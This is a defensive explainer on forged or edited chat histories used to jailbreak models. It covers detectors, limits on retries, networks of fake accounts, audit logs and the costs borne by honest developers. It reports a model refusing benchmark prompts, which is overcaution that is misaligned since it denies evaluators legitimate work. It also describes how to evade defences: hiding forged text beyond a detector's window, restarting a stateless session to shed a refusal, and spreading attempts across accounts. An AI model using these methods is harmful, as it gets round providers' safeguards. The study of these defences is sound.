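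After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic used a comparable method to search about 481 million past transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, or about 1.9%. Like an edit, internet access is usually harmless, and software can look for it with little computation. But because these were past transcripts, Claude's review didn't keep a user waiting.

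In live use, a provider would probably do best to combine an edit with the evidence from the content. One way is to multiply the odds of abuse:

odds for an edited conversation = odds for an unedited one with the same content × 19

The factor of 19 comes from the invented example, and a provider would have to measure its own. If an unedited conversation has a 0.1% chance of being abuse, judging by its content, an edited conversation with the same content would have about a 1.9% chance. With a threshold of 1%, the provider would escalate only the edited one. An edited recipe would stay far below the threshold, and a plainly dangerous request would exceed it with or without an edit.

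This calculation assumes that edits are equally informative for all kinds of content, which is probably false. For example, developers who test safety systems edit histories about dangerous subjects as part of their job. Attackers would also learn to avoid the edits that count against them, so the factor would need regular updating.

### Detectors that read the whole conversation

In 2026, several groups published detectors that judge a whole conversation instead of one message at a time. They could serve as the second check, or as the first if they use little enough compute. How useful they are against forged turns depends partly on which turns they read.

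*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that a detector was more accurate when it had the earlier user messages than when it scored each user message alone. The share of harmless conversations it wrongly flagged fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. But the added history contains only user messages, so the detector would miss a forged assistant turn.

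The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) processes both sides of the conversation. It summarises each turn separately, then compares the summaries and looks back at individual words where necessary. This takes much less computation than having one model relate every word to every other. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe conversations, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The detector had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 98,626 labelled conversations with many of the same kinds of attack.

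About 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks, far more than in real traffic. On the 50,000 edited conversations in the invented example, the same error rates would mean catching 46 of the 50 abusive ones and wrongly flagging about 1,400 others. Escalating that many conversations would be reasonable, but refusing them would turn away many legitimate users.

Hu and colleagues assume that the target model or its software produced the assistant turns. Their detector reads only the first 256 tokens of each turn and the latest 24 turns, so someone could hide a forged passage at the end of a long message. In jailbreak conversations, it gave the most weight to later user turns, which suits gradual attacks but could make it miss a forged assistant reply.

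Another approach is to check the model's answer before the user sees it. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a detector called TurnGate to find the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. The same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how much detail the model gives, so TurnGate reads the pending reply along with the history. It failed to stop 17.7% of harmful conversations in time and blocked 16.6% of harmless ones, though the researchers had designed the harmless ones to resemble attacks. When an automated attacker could adapt to being blocked, its success rate rose from 26% after one round of attempts to nearly 68% after five.

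Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, let suspicion build up over the conversation. Another model rates each new message from 1 to 5, and the system adds a score based on the earlier turns:

risk = current rating + (1 − (current rating − 1) / 4) × history score

The system gives the history full weight when the new message looks harmless and no weight when the message already has the highest rating. That would suit a history where the danger lies in earlier turns and the latest message is only "go on". Across two small models and two multi-turn attacks, the system cut attack success from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Refusals on a set of harmless requests rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%.

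THRD relies on judgements it made at earlier turns, including one about the model's previous reply. If a client submits an entirely invented history, the provider has no record of earlier turns and would have to judge all the supplied ones. THRD also refuses everything after its first refusal. On a stateless API, a user could escape that rule by starting again with an edited history, unless the provider kept a record of the refusal.

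Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard addresses a different problem: where to set the threshold. The provider collects n conversations in which people tried to jailbreak the model and chooses the loosest threshold that stops at least γ × (n + 1) of them in time. With 59 conversations and a target γ of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 57. On average, it will then stop at least 95% of new attacks if they come from the same mix as the collected ones.

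The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless conversations are stopped, so a system that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. When the researchers allowed 5% of harmless conversations to be stopped, between 3.4% and 19.8% of attacks succeeded on five of their six test sets. On the sixth, which combined human-written attacks with a model set up to comply easily, 47.2% succeeded. The guarantee also failed in some tests with unfamiliar attack strategies. A provider that wanted the guarantee to cover forged histories would have to include them in the collection.

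There are no published results for any of these detectors on forged assistant turns. Those that check assistant turns could probably recognise harmful text there regardless of who wrote it, but their error rates were measured on conversations with real model replies.

### Responses to a flag

Once a provider has flagged a conversation, it can do several things short of refusing.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Effect on an attacker |
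|---|---|---|
| Allow the request | None | None, unless another safeguard catches it |
| Mark the turn as unverified | The model may rely too little on a useful edit | The forged turn may lose influence |
| Use a more cautious model | Often a weaker answer | A less useful answer or a refusal |
| Ask the user about the edit | A delay | Little, because the attacker can lie |
| Refuse | No answer | Blocks this attempt |

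If the only evidence is an edit and the check for harm finds nothing, the provider should normally allow the request. As a small additional step, the provider could mark the edited turn as one the model didn't write, using a label that the client can't add or remove. A general warning about tampering made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to abandon answers that were its own. Labelling only the edited turn might avoid that, since the model could still rely on the others. The label would still need testing on harmful requests, because a model can correctly identify a passage as not its own and still follow it.

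Switching to another model is already a common way to handle content flags. Anthropic recommends a replacement model for some kinds of refusal, and developers can have the API switch automatically. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the switch is visible. A less capable model can still help a user who was flagged by mistake, and it can do less damage if the flag was correct.

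Legitimate users can lose a lot from the switch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, it passed every prompt to Opus 4.8.

Switching models is also an imperfect defence against a forged turn, because the second model receives the same history and may resist it no better. If the first model stops partway through a streamed reply, Anthropic's API has the second model continue from the text already written, which resembles a prefill. For a suspicious history, it would be safer to discard the partial reply and start again, as the API does when it isn't streaming. An edit could also undo the switch on later turns, because Anthropic recognises the conversation by its hash.

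Asking the user about a suspicious edit makes most sense in a chat product, where someone can explain that they corrected a name or pasted in an old answer. Many API requests come from software, with nobody present to reply. An explanation shouldn't override evidence of harm, because attackers have the strongest reason to invent one.

Whether to refuse depends on how bad the abuse would be. In the invented example, the second check flags about 48 abusive conversations and 500 legitimate ones. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if one successful abuse is more than about ten times as bad as one wrongful refusal. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, but a profane rant probably doesn't.

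Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its billing. It charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model writes anything, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to refusals about biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of hidden reasoning, where Anthropic finds few false positives. Anthropic does not charge for refusals about cybersecurity at that stage.

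## Limits on repeated editing, and audit trails

Someone whose edited conversation fails to jailbreak a model can change a word and try again. A check that covers only one conversation at a time treats each try as new, so the person gets as many chances as the provider allows. Providers can limit the number of tries and keep a record of edits for investigators to examine later.

### How repeated attempts add up

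If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts and about 87% in 100. Ten accounts limited to five attempts each have 50 attempts between them, which gives a chance of about 64%.

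When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds depends mostly on p × k. With 100 attempts at p = 2%, halving the number of attempts lowers the overall chance of success to about 64%, and halving p lowers it to about 63%. If better training reduced p to 0.02%, the overall chance of success in 100 attempts would be only about 2%, and limiting the number of attempts would add little.

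In their study of jailbreak benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sent 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open-weight model. One try at each request produced no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, half of the requests got at least one answer that another model judged harmful. If all the requests were equally difficult, a success rate of about 0.7% per attempt would explain this. Some of the successes may be mistakes by the judging model, which had 100 chances to make one on each request.

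Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. If a model always outputs its most likely next word, an attacker gains almost nothing by sending the same request again. Most chat services add some randomness, which is why the "try again" button gives a different answer.

Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them succeed on 4% of attempts and the other half never do, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts will succeed on only 49% of requests, compared with 87% if every request had a 2% success rate. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) fitted a statistical model to repeated attempts on five small open-weight models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fit implies that about two-thirds of harmful requests had a success rate between 0.2% and 7% per attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would range from 19% to more than 99%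 for these requests, so a single value of p is inaccurate for both easy and hard requests.

The formula also underestimates an attacker's chance of success because people can learn from their failures. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests and send them from accounts that the provider can't connect. A simulated attacker succeeded 47.2% of the time with a fixed plan and 99.4% of the time when it adjusted its plan according to which requests the provider allowed or blocked.

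### What a provider can limit

The simplest limit covers all requests, but its usual purpose is probably to share out computing capacity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, subscribers on two of its paid plans could send 160 messages every three hours, after which the chat continued on a smaller model. That limit would allow a hundred jailbreak attempts in one three-hour period. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes everyday text chats on the free plan as unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse.

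A much stricter limit still wouldn't stop a patient attacker. Someone who makes five attempts a day reaches 100 in 20 days, and five messages a day doesn't look unusual. A provider can make the limit more specific, but attackers can get around each version.

| What the provider counts | What it slows down | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | Rapid automated attempts | Spread the attempts over days |
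| Regenerations | Asking again in the same words | Change a word, so that the request counts as new |
| Edits to one turn | Rewording a refused request | Edit another turn or start a new chat |
| Flagged edits only | Edits that follow a refusal or fail a content check | Look for edits that the check misses |

A limit that counts only flagged edits affects the fewest honest users. AATMF recommends looking for a refusal followed by an edit and then a compliant answer, and for conversations with unusually many edits. It rates limits on edits and regenerations as a medium-strength measure, below making a refusal persist after the user edits the message that caused it. It doesn't report tests of either measure. The ranking is plausible, because a persistent refusal makes each new attempt less likely to succeed, while a limit only reduces the number of attempts.

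No major AI provider appears to publish a limit on how many times users can edit a message. The nearest example is the ChatGPT update that left some users able to edit only their latest message. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that they also couldn't regenerate earlier replies after sending a new message. Users in *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* say the change was meant to make conversations load faster, so it wasn't a security measure. It would have given little protection, since people could still edit the latest message as often as they liked. The later help page for GPT-5.5 says users can edit any of their messages and retry any reply.

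The workplace chat app Webex lets users edit a message only ten times, according to its help page *Edit Messages*. The same limit in an AI chat would let a user reword a refused request ten times. After that, the user would have to send a new message, which takes a few seconds.

Limits become more effective when repeated attempts also increase the risk of losing the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and the provider independently detects 10% of attempts, blocks them and closes the account. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is

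p × (1 − q) / (p + q − p × q) = 0.018 / 0.118, or about 15%

where q is the detection rate. The attacker can't improve on 15% by trying more often from the same account. With ten accounts, though, the chance rises to about 81%. A provider also shouldn't close an account after one flag in practice, since honest people who edit a lot would collect flags too.

### Networks of fake accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how many accounts an attacker can obtain. The company says three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used its answers to train their own models without permission. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, although some accounts may have made far more than others. Someone using the full 160-message allowance on ChatGPT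 could send 670 messages in little more than 12 hours.

The developers got access through services that resell Claude. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic traced the campaigns by matching internet addresses and technical details of requests across accounts and, in DeepSeek's case, also shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The company has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. The campaigns aimed to copy Claude's abilities, not jailbreak it, but the same networks could spread jailbreak attempts that use edited histories over thousands of accounts. On some models, Anthropic now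 ties encrypted reasoning to the account that produced it, partly to make it harder for distillers to move transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

A provider can search for such patterns while the conversations are ongoing. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the conversations together. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review even if none would have alone.

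In simulated traffic, this monitor detected attacks spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than one that checked each conversation separately. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which matters for a provider with hundreds of millions of users.

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to catch cyberattacks split into harmless-looking tasks. In two months of adversarial testing, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. People who forge histories are likely to do the same with a forged turn that worked, and each copy gives the provider another chance to notice it.

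Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested ten policies on 91 forbidden tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces of work. They allowed a policy to block at most 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these caps or failed to stop the attacks. They also prove that no monitor can determine from the requests alone whether unconnected accounts are sharing answers.

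Forged histories should be easier to detect than these attacks. Sun and colleagues chose tasks whose parts are each acceptable, whereas a conversation with a forged turn usually contains both a harmful subject and an edit. Their proof still applies to limits on attempts, because a provider that can't link ten accounts can't count their attempts together.

They also say a defence can work if honest people mostly use long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because the provider can then be stricter with new accounts. Anthropic did something similar when it initially enforced its prefix check only on new accounts. This advantage disappears if the attacker can keep retrying and learn from each block, or if many honest users are new as well.

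A provider can also make new accounts more expensive. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that each replacement account costs an attacker something, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks. If 2% of attempts succeed and each account allows five attempts, an attacker needs about ten accounts on average for one success. Those accounts would cost about $5 in total at 50 cents each, or about $200 at $20 each. The higher price would discourage a casual attacker, but not a company training a competing model.

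### What to record about an edit

Limits and account checks will miss some attempts, but an audit trail lets the provider find out afterwards what happened. A useful entry shows the turn before and after the edit, and who made the change. The entry below uses the knock-knock joke from earlier, with invented details.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Place in the history | Conversation 34, turn 2, assistant |
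| Original text | Who's there? |
| Replacement | Sorry, I only do riddles. |
| Author of the original | The model, with its exact version |
| Author of the replacement | The client |
| Account and session | Account 12, session 7 |
| Time | December 1, 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| What followed | The same model answered, and no check flagged the reply |
| Link to the previous entry | The hash of that entry |

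If someone deletes a turn, the replacement text in the audit entry is empty. If someone branches the conversation, the entry should show where the new branch starts and keep the old branch.

The software should log each edit when it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance against reconstructing the record after a task is finished. Under that guidance, the record should also include the result of any policy check and the name of the person who authorised an action. These details would help to distinguish a developer's approved test from an attack.

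Some software already keeps old versions of edited messages. According to the *Message Editing Guide* for AgentChatBus, a messaging system for AI agents, each edit adds a record to a separate table, and the message itself shows the number of edits and the time of the last one. Optimizely's Opal Chat gives an edited message a counter, such as "1 of 2", and arrows for switching between versions.

A stateless API makes this harder. The provider receives the edited history but has the original only if it stored its own reply. An authentication code would show that the text had changed but would not recover the original. To fill in the second row of the table, the provider would have to keep its replies for some time.

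### How to make deletions show

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. An intruder may get around that rule, so the log should also make changes detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that links its entries with hashes, much like the chained codes for conversation turns. If someone changes or deletes an entry, a checking program reports the first mismatch.

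As with conversation turns, the chain alone doesn't reveal entries deleted from the end. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, therefore stores the length of the chain and its latest hash in a separate file. Because that file is on the same machine as the log, an intruder who controls the machine could change both. They could also rewrite an old entry and recompute every hash after it.

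Giving the latest hash to someone else is safer. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling the actions of AI agents, periodically combines a batch of log entries into one hash and has it timestamped. An auditor can then check the log against these timestamps without trusting the company that runs it.

The combined hash is the top of a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the company supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level. Doubling the size of the log adds one level, so proofs stay small. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates.

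Audit trails don't help if an entry never reaches the log. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a log lost 9.66% of its records without any error when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight. A large chat service handles thousands of conversations at once, so its software needs to queue new entries and number them before writing them. A gap in the numbers then shows that an entry is missing.

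### Investigations, appeals and hidden tracks

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, lists tampering with a user's chat history as technique AML.T0092, *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*. According to the entry, an intruder who has misused somebody's account may delete messages, edit them or create new chats to hide a lasting change to the model's behaviour or their attempts to find out private information about the user.

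The intruder needs either the victim's login tokens (the codes that keep a user signed in) or direct access to the chat window. The victim may not notice, because many chat programs load the history only when the user opens the conversation. PromptRiskDB, which republishes the catalogue, lists no linked defences and one case study, which involves exposed control panels for the AI agent ClawdBot.

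A separate append-only log keeps any message the intruder deletes from the chat, as long as the stolen login doesn't also give access to the log. The entry will show the victim's account, because the intruder used it, so the example above also records the session. An unfamiliar session in the middle of the night would help the victim show that someone else made the edits.

The same record helps people who lose access by mistake. OpenAI tells users to contact support if they think a restriction was an error, and says it will restore access if it finds no behaviour that violates its policies. A reviewer who has both versions of each edited turn, rather than just a count of edits, can tell a novelist who reworked a scene 40 times from someone who replaced 40 refusals with agreement.

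For bans, the most useful feature of an audit trail is probably search. If one account used a forged turn to obtain something dangerous, the provider can search for the same replacement text elsewhere and review the accounts that used it. An exact search misses reworded copies, but grouping by similarity, as in the monitor by Brown and colleagues, would help find them. An audit trail can prevent later harmful answers but not the first, because the provider searches it only after the model has answered.

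### Retention and deletion

The log is useful only until it is deleted. *ChatGPT вас не забув* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that OpenAI may keep a copy of temporary ChatGPT chats for 30 days for safety reasons, although these chats are meant to leave no trace in the user's account. Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models sets the same period.

Keeping log entries for thirty days is long enough to reveal many slow attacks. Someone who makes five attempts a day makes 150 in that time, and at a 2% success rate would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Thirty days may be too short for appeals, because a person who contests a ban after six weeks could find that the evidence has been deleted. A provider could keep entries about flagged edits for longer and delete the rest after thirty days.

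Customers with a zero data retention agreement are the hardest case because the provider can't keep the original or the replacement, so it can't produce the kind of entry described above. Depending on the contract, it might still be able to record that account 12 sent a history with an invalid code at a certain time. The customer can keep the full record, but that doesn't help a provider that suspects the customer.

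Deletion rights seem to conflict with a log that nobody may delete from. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions that include legal claims. *Mandato* reduces the conflict by logging a hash in place of sensitive values. For a chat, the entry would contain

commitment = H(random value ∥ text of the turn)

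and the company would store the text and the random value elsewhere. It can later reveal both to prove what the turn said. If the user has the right to erase the text, the company deletes both, and the chain stays valid because it covers only the hash. The random value prevents someone from guessing a short message, hashing the guess and comparing the results. After the deletion, investigators can still see that account 12 changed a turn, but not what it said. The account number may itself be personal data, so the company still needs a legal reason to keep the entry.

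### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires companies that provide or use such systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* notes that the EU has deferred them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports both new dates.

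Whether a chatbot is high-risk, and therefore needs logs, depends mainly on its use. One that screens job applicants, for example, will need them. The Act doesn't mention edited chat histories, but the logs should make it possible to trace events such as an edit that changes how the system rates an applicant.

A company can't meet all its duties by logging alone. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that Article 14 separately requires oversight by people who can interpret the system's output and intervene. In the job applicant's case, that means someone with the authority to look at the altered turn and reverse the rating.

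## What the defences cost people who edit for ordinary reasons

The burden of these defences falls mostly on developers. Anthropic says its own apps handle preserved thinking automatically, so people who use Claude there don't have to do anything. Developers who build on the API have to find every place where their software changes an earlier message. Anthropic accepts that such changes have legitimate uses and offers replacements for the common ones, but some replacements do less than the original edits.

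### Correcting a typing error

In a chat product, people usually correct a message by branching, which leaves no later replies or reasoning to conflict with the correction. It's harder to correct an early message while keeping the rest of the conversation. A server-held history normally doesn't allow it, and chained authentication codes would fail from the corrected turn onwards. The prefix check also fails if the client returns reasoning from later turns.

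The user can instead add a message at the end, such as "I meant Austria, not Australia." Every defence allows this, but the mistake stays in the history, and the model may already have based several replies on it.

OpenAI introduced a check like Anthropic's with its GPT-6.2 models, which it says is one of its safeguards against distillation. The two companies treat the same edits differently.

| Change to the history before a piece of reasoning | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 models |
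|---|---|---|
| Correcting a word | Returns an error, unless the developer has asked the API to drop the reasoning | Drops the reasoning and answers |
| Deleting a whole message | Same as above | Keeps the reasoning |
| Adding a message at the end of the conversation | Keeps the reasoning | Keeps the reasoning |

OpenAI's version is easier on honest users, because correcting a typo never stops a task. But a developer who doesn't read the response's list of dropped reasoning may notice only that the answers have got worse. The deletion rule also lets someone remove a refusal and keep all the later reasoning.

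An honest developer who gets Anthropic's error can't clear it by resending the request. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, fixing the code doesn't help a conversation whose stored history already contains the edit. The developer has to either remove the failing reasoning from the history by hand or ask the API to drop it each time they send a later request. The error message can show what changed, which makes the fault easier to find.

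Sometimes the software makes a correction nobody asked for. In *fix(provider): preserve redacted_thinking blocks and fix signature validation*, DonaldoDes traced rejected requests partly to code that trimmed trailing spaces from Claude's reasoning text. The trimmed text meant the same but no longer passed the signature check.

### Fixing the format of a reply

Developers often used prefills to get replies that other software could read. For example, a reply that starts with `{"name": "` will probably continue as structured data. When the Claude 4.6 models began rejecting prefills, code that used them failed with an error.

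In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax offered other developers a workaround, a wrapper around Anthropic's software library that removes the prefill from the request and adds a system prompt instruction telling Claude to start its reply with the same text. ProAndMax complains that Anthropic gave no warning period, but older Claude models kept accepting prefills for months, so the change affected developers only when they switched to a newer model.

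ProAndMax says the output is the same, but Claude can disobey an instruction, whereas it couldn't avoid a prefill. The workaround is therefore less reliable for developers and less useful for jailbreaks. It could create a different weakness on websites like those Kaya and colleagues studied. If a site accepts assistant turns from visitors' browsers and uses this wrapper, a visitor's forged turn could end up in the system prompt, where it would carry more authority.

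Anthropic's replacement for prefills is structured outputs, which make the reply fit a format the developer has specified. Some developers had instead forced the model to call a tool, then read the data from the tool's input. Six newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject that too, so developers who moved from prefills to forced tool calls have had to change their code twice. Structured outputs also don't help someone who wants a poem to open with a particular line. That person can only ask for the line, with no guarantee that the model will comply.

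The ban also affected people who had never tried to use a prefill. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of Google's coding tool Antigravity describe Claude sessions that ran for several minutes and then failed, in some cases with the error about prefills. One user lost 130 paid credits without getting a result, and another lost 500. The first user suspected that Antigravity had left an unfinished assistant message at the end of the history, which the API then rejected as a prefill. Another user reported the problem had lasted at least three months.

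### Supplying example dialogues

Developers often start a history with invented exchanges that show the model what a good answer looks like. Preserved thinking allows this if the examples stay the same throughout the conversation. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that assistant turns don't need to begin with reasoning, so an invented turn is valid history. Software that picks new examples to suit each question will fail the check if it also returns earlier reasoning.

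A stricter defence would cause more trouble. If a provider accepted only assistant turns with a valid authentication code, developers would have to put their examples in the system prompt or a user message. Examples in a user message would look much like the imitation histories that Wei and colleagues used for jailbreaks, so a filter might flag them. The provider could avoid this by letting developers declare example turns and issuing codes for them.

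Training a model to give its earlier turns less authority may also make examples written as earlier turns less effective. Anyone who trains a model this way should test whether such examples still work.

### Compaction

A long conversation eventually reaches the model's input limit, so software has to shorten it by editing the history. TanStack's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for a programming library, describes three ways to do this: dropping the oldest messages, replacing them with a summary, or blanking out old tool results.

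Anthropic considers compaction by the client the most likely reason developers will need to change their code. The prefix check causes no trouble if a summary replaces the whole conversation, because no earlier reasoning remains. But many developers summarise only the older turns and keep the recent ones word for word, since the model may need their exact details. The reasoning in those recent turns then fails the check, because Claude produced it after the full history and it now follows a summary.

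Anthropic's *Compaction overview* compares the developer's own summaries with two services that run on Anthropic's servers.

| Method | Who decides when to summarise | Can recent turns stay word for word? | Can those turns keep their reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own summary | The developer | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's compaction on demand | The developer | Yes | Yes, under certain conditions |
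| Anthropic's compaction at a set length | The API | Yes, with extra code | No |

Developers can also let Anthropic trim old tool results. The client keeps and sends the full history, and the server removes the old results just before the history reaches Claude. Anthropic's *Context editing* states that this trimming never invalidates reasoning.

Even software for testing AI safety edits histories this way. The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, has a compaction method that clears old reasoning and then old tool results. By default, it keeps the reasoning from one turn and the results of three tool calls. The reasoning it keeps may come after results it has removed, in which case the edited history would probably fail Anthropic's check.

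Leaving compaction to the provider protects the summary from forgery but can reduce the developer's control over what it contains. OpenAI encrypts the summary it returns, so developers can't check whether it leaves out an important instruction. Anthropic lets developers write their own instructions for the summary, which gives them some control over its contents.

### Changing tools or instructions during a task

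Software that runs AI agents often inserts a reminder for a single turn, for example that the user can't see a tool's output, and deletes it from the next request. Under the prefix check, this deletion invalidates any reasoning that came after the reminder. Anthropic instead offers a system message that applies only to the current turn. The client keeps sending the message in later requests, but according to OpenRouter, the model no longer sees it and the developer no longer pays for it.

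To make a lasting change, the developer can add a new system message instead of rewriting the original system prompt. Anthropic also has a beta feature that lets developers add or remove tools without changing earlier turns. OpenAI lets developers add tools in a similar way.

Adding to the history is often cheaper than editing it, even without any security check. Providers cache their processing of a history and reuse it if the next request starts with exactly the same text. On Claude Fable 5.1, new input costs $10 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.25, according to Anthropic. Reading a 200,000-token history from the cache costs 5 cents, while processing it again after an edit near the beginning costs about $2. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, adds its planning mode instructions to the conversation instead of changing the system prompt.

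The replacements can also have faults. LiteLLM reported in July 2026 that a system message partway through a conversation could make Claude Code sessions lose their cache on Amazon's Bedrock service. The only sign was a change in the number of cached tokens, which LiteLLM's tests didn't measure.

Developers who can't rewrite their code immediately can have the API drop the reasoning that fails the check. OpenRouter suggests using this setting as an audit, by running a session and logging what the API drops. Leaving it on permanently could be expensive, because the extra tokens Anthropic warns about are output tokens, which cost five times as much as new input tokens on Fable 5.1.

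### Moving a chat between models or companies

A developer who switches between Claude models should keep sending the whole history, including reasoning that the new model can't read. Anthropic describes one exception, for models that don't accept system messages partway through a conversation. The developer has to leave those messages out of requests to these models and put them back for the others, and forgetting to put them back counts as an edit.

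Customers who move a chat to another company's model can carry over only the visible text, because each company encrypts its models' reasoning. If a provider required proof that its own model had written every assistant turn, customers could no longer bring in a chat from a competitor unless the provider made an exception.

Storing a conversation's history on the server can make it harder to switch models. In *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a developer reports that a conversation stored by OpenAI's API wouldn't continue on a model without reasoning. The developer couldn't find a way to delete the stored reasoning, and the only alternative seemed to be managing the history themselves. Another report, *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, describes stored conversations that lost every assistant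 message except the latest. Developers who keep their own copy of the history can detect and repair such a fault.

With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also drops reasoning if the developer's identifier for the end user changes between requests. This addresses a gap in Anthropic's account rule, which treats all visitors to a company's chatbot as one account. But a developer who starts sending identifiers halfway through a conversation will lose the earlier reasoning, even though the user is the same person.

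### The January 2026 fault

On January 23, 2026, Anthropic's servers rejected genuine thinking blocks as having invalid signatures. The fault affected developers who mixed requests between Anthropic's own API and the Claude services on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each service worked normally by itself. Developers have good reasons to use several, such as staying online when one fails.

According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), the company announced at 05:09 UTC that it had identified the problem, and 13 minutes later it advised developers to stop mixing the services. It announced a fix at 07:32. New requests then worked, but reasoning that Claude had produced since midnight could still fail if a developer sent it to a different service, so some conversations stayed broken.

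This happened more than seven months before Anthropic launched the prefix check, and it involved the simpler test of whether a block is genuine. The affected developers hadn't changed anything. A provider that treats every failed check as evidence of tampering would have flagged them all, and one that closed accounts automatically could have banned them.

### Removing secrets and injected text

A password pasted into a chat by accident has to be removed from the history, and so does text that an attacker has planted in a web page or document to manipulate the model. An append-only history prevents this because users can only add a correction at the end, which leaves the original text in place.

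Anthropic tells developers to remove the secret or injected text and every thinking block after the place where it first appeared. Claude may have repeated the secret in its reasoning, where the developer can't see it but an attack like the one by Panfilov and colleagues might recover it. Injected instructions may have influenced all the reasoning that followed.

Claude then has to continue without that reasoning. The developer loses nearly all of it if the password appeared in the second turn of a long task, but only a little if the password appeared in the latest turn.

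Under OpenAI's rules, blanking out a password in an old tool result is safer than deleting the whole result. Blanking it out counts as an edit, so the API automatically drops the reasoning that came after the result. Deleting the result doesn't count as an edit, and later reasoning that may contain the password stays in use, so a careful developer would delete that reasoning too.

### Writing fiction

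A novelist may want to rewrite a scene the model wrote and have it continue from the new version. Technically, the edited reply is a forged turn. Most chat products don't let users change the model's words, so the novelist has to paste the revised scene into a new message. The old scene stays in the history, and the model may bring back a character the novelist has cut. Starting a new chat with the latest manuscript avoids this but loses the discussion of the plot.

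The novelist's software can use the API to replace the paragraph and leave out the reasoning from earlier turns. Losing that reasoning probably matters less for a story than for a long coding task.

Crime writers would have more trouble than most users with a system that sends edits about dangerous subjects to a second check, because they revise often and their characters discuss poison. The second check would have to read enough of the story to recognise it as fiction, but jailbreakers also present their requests as fiction. Limits on the number of edits would also hinder crime writers.

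### Safety research on constructed histories

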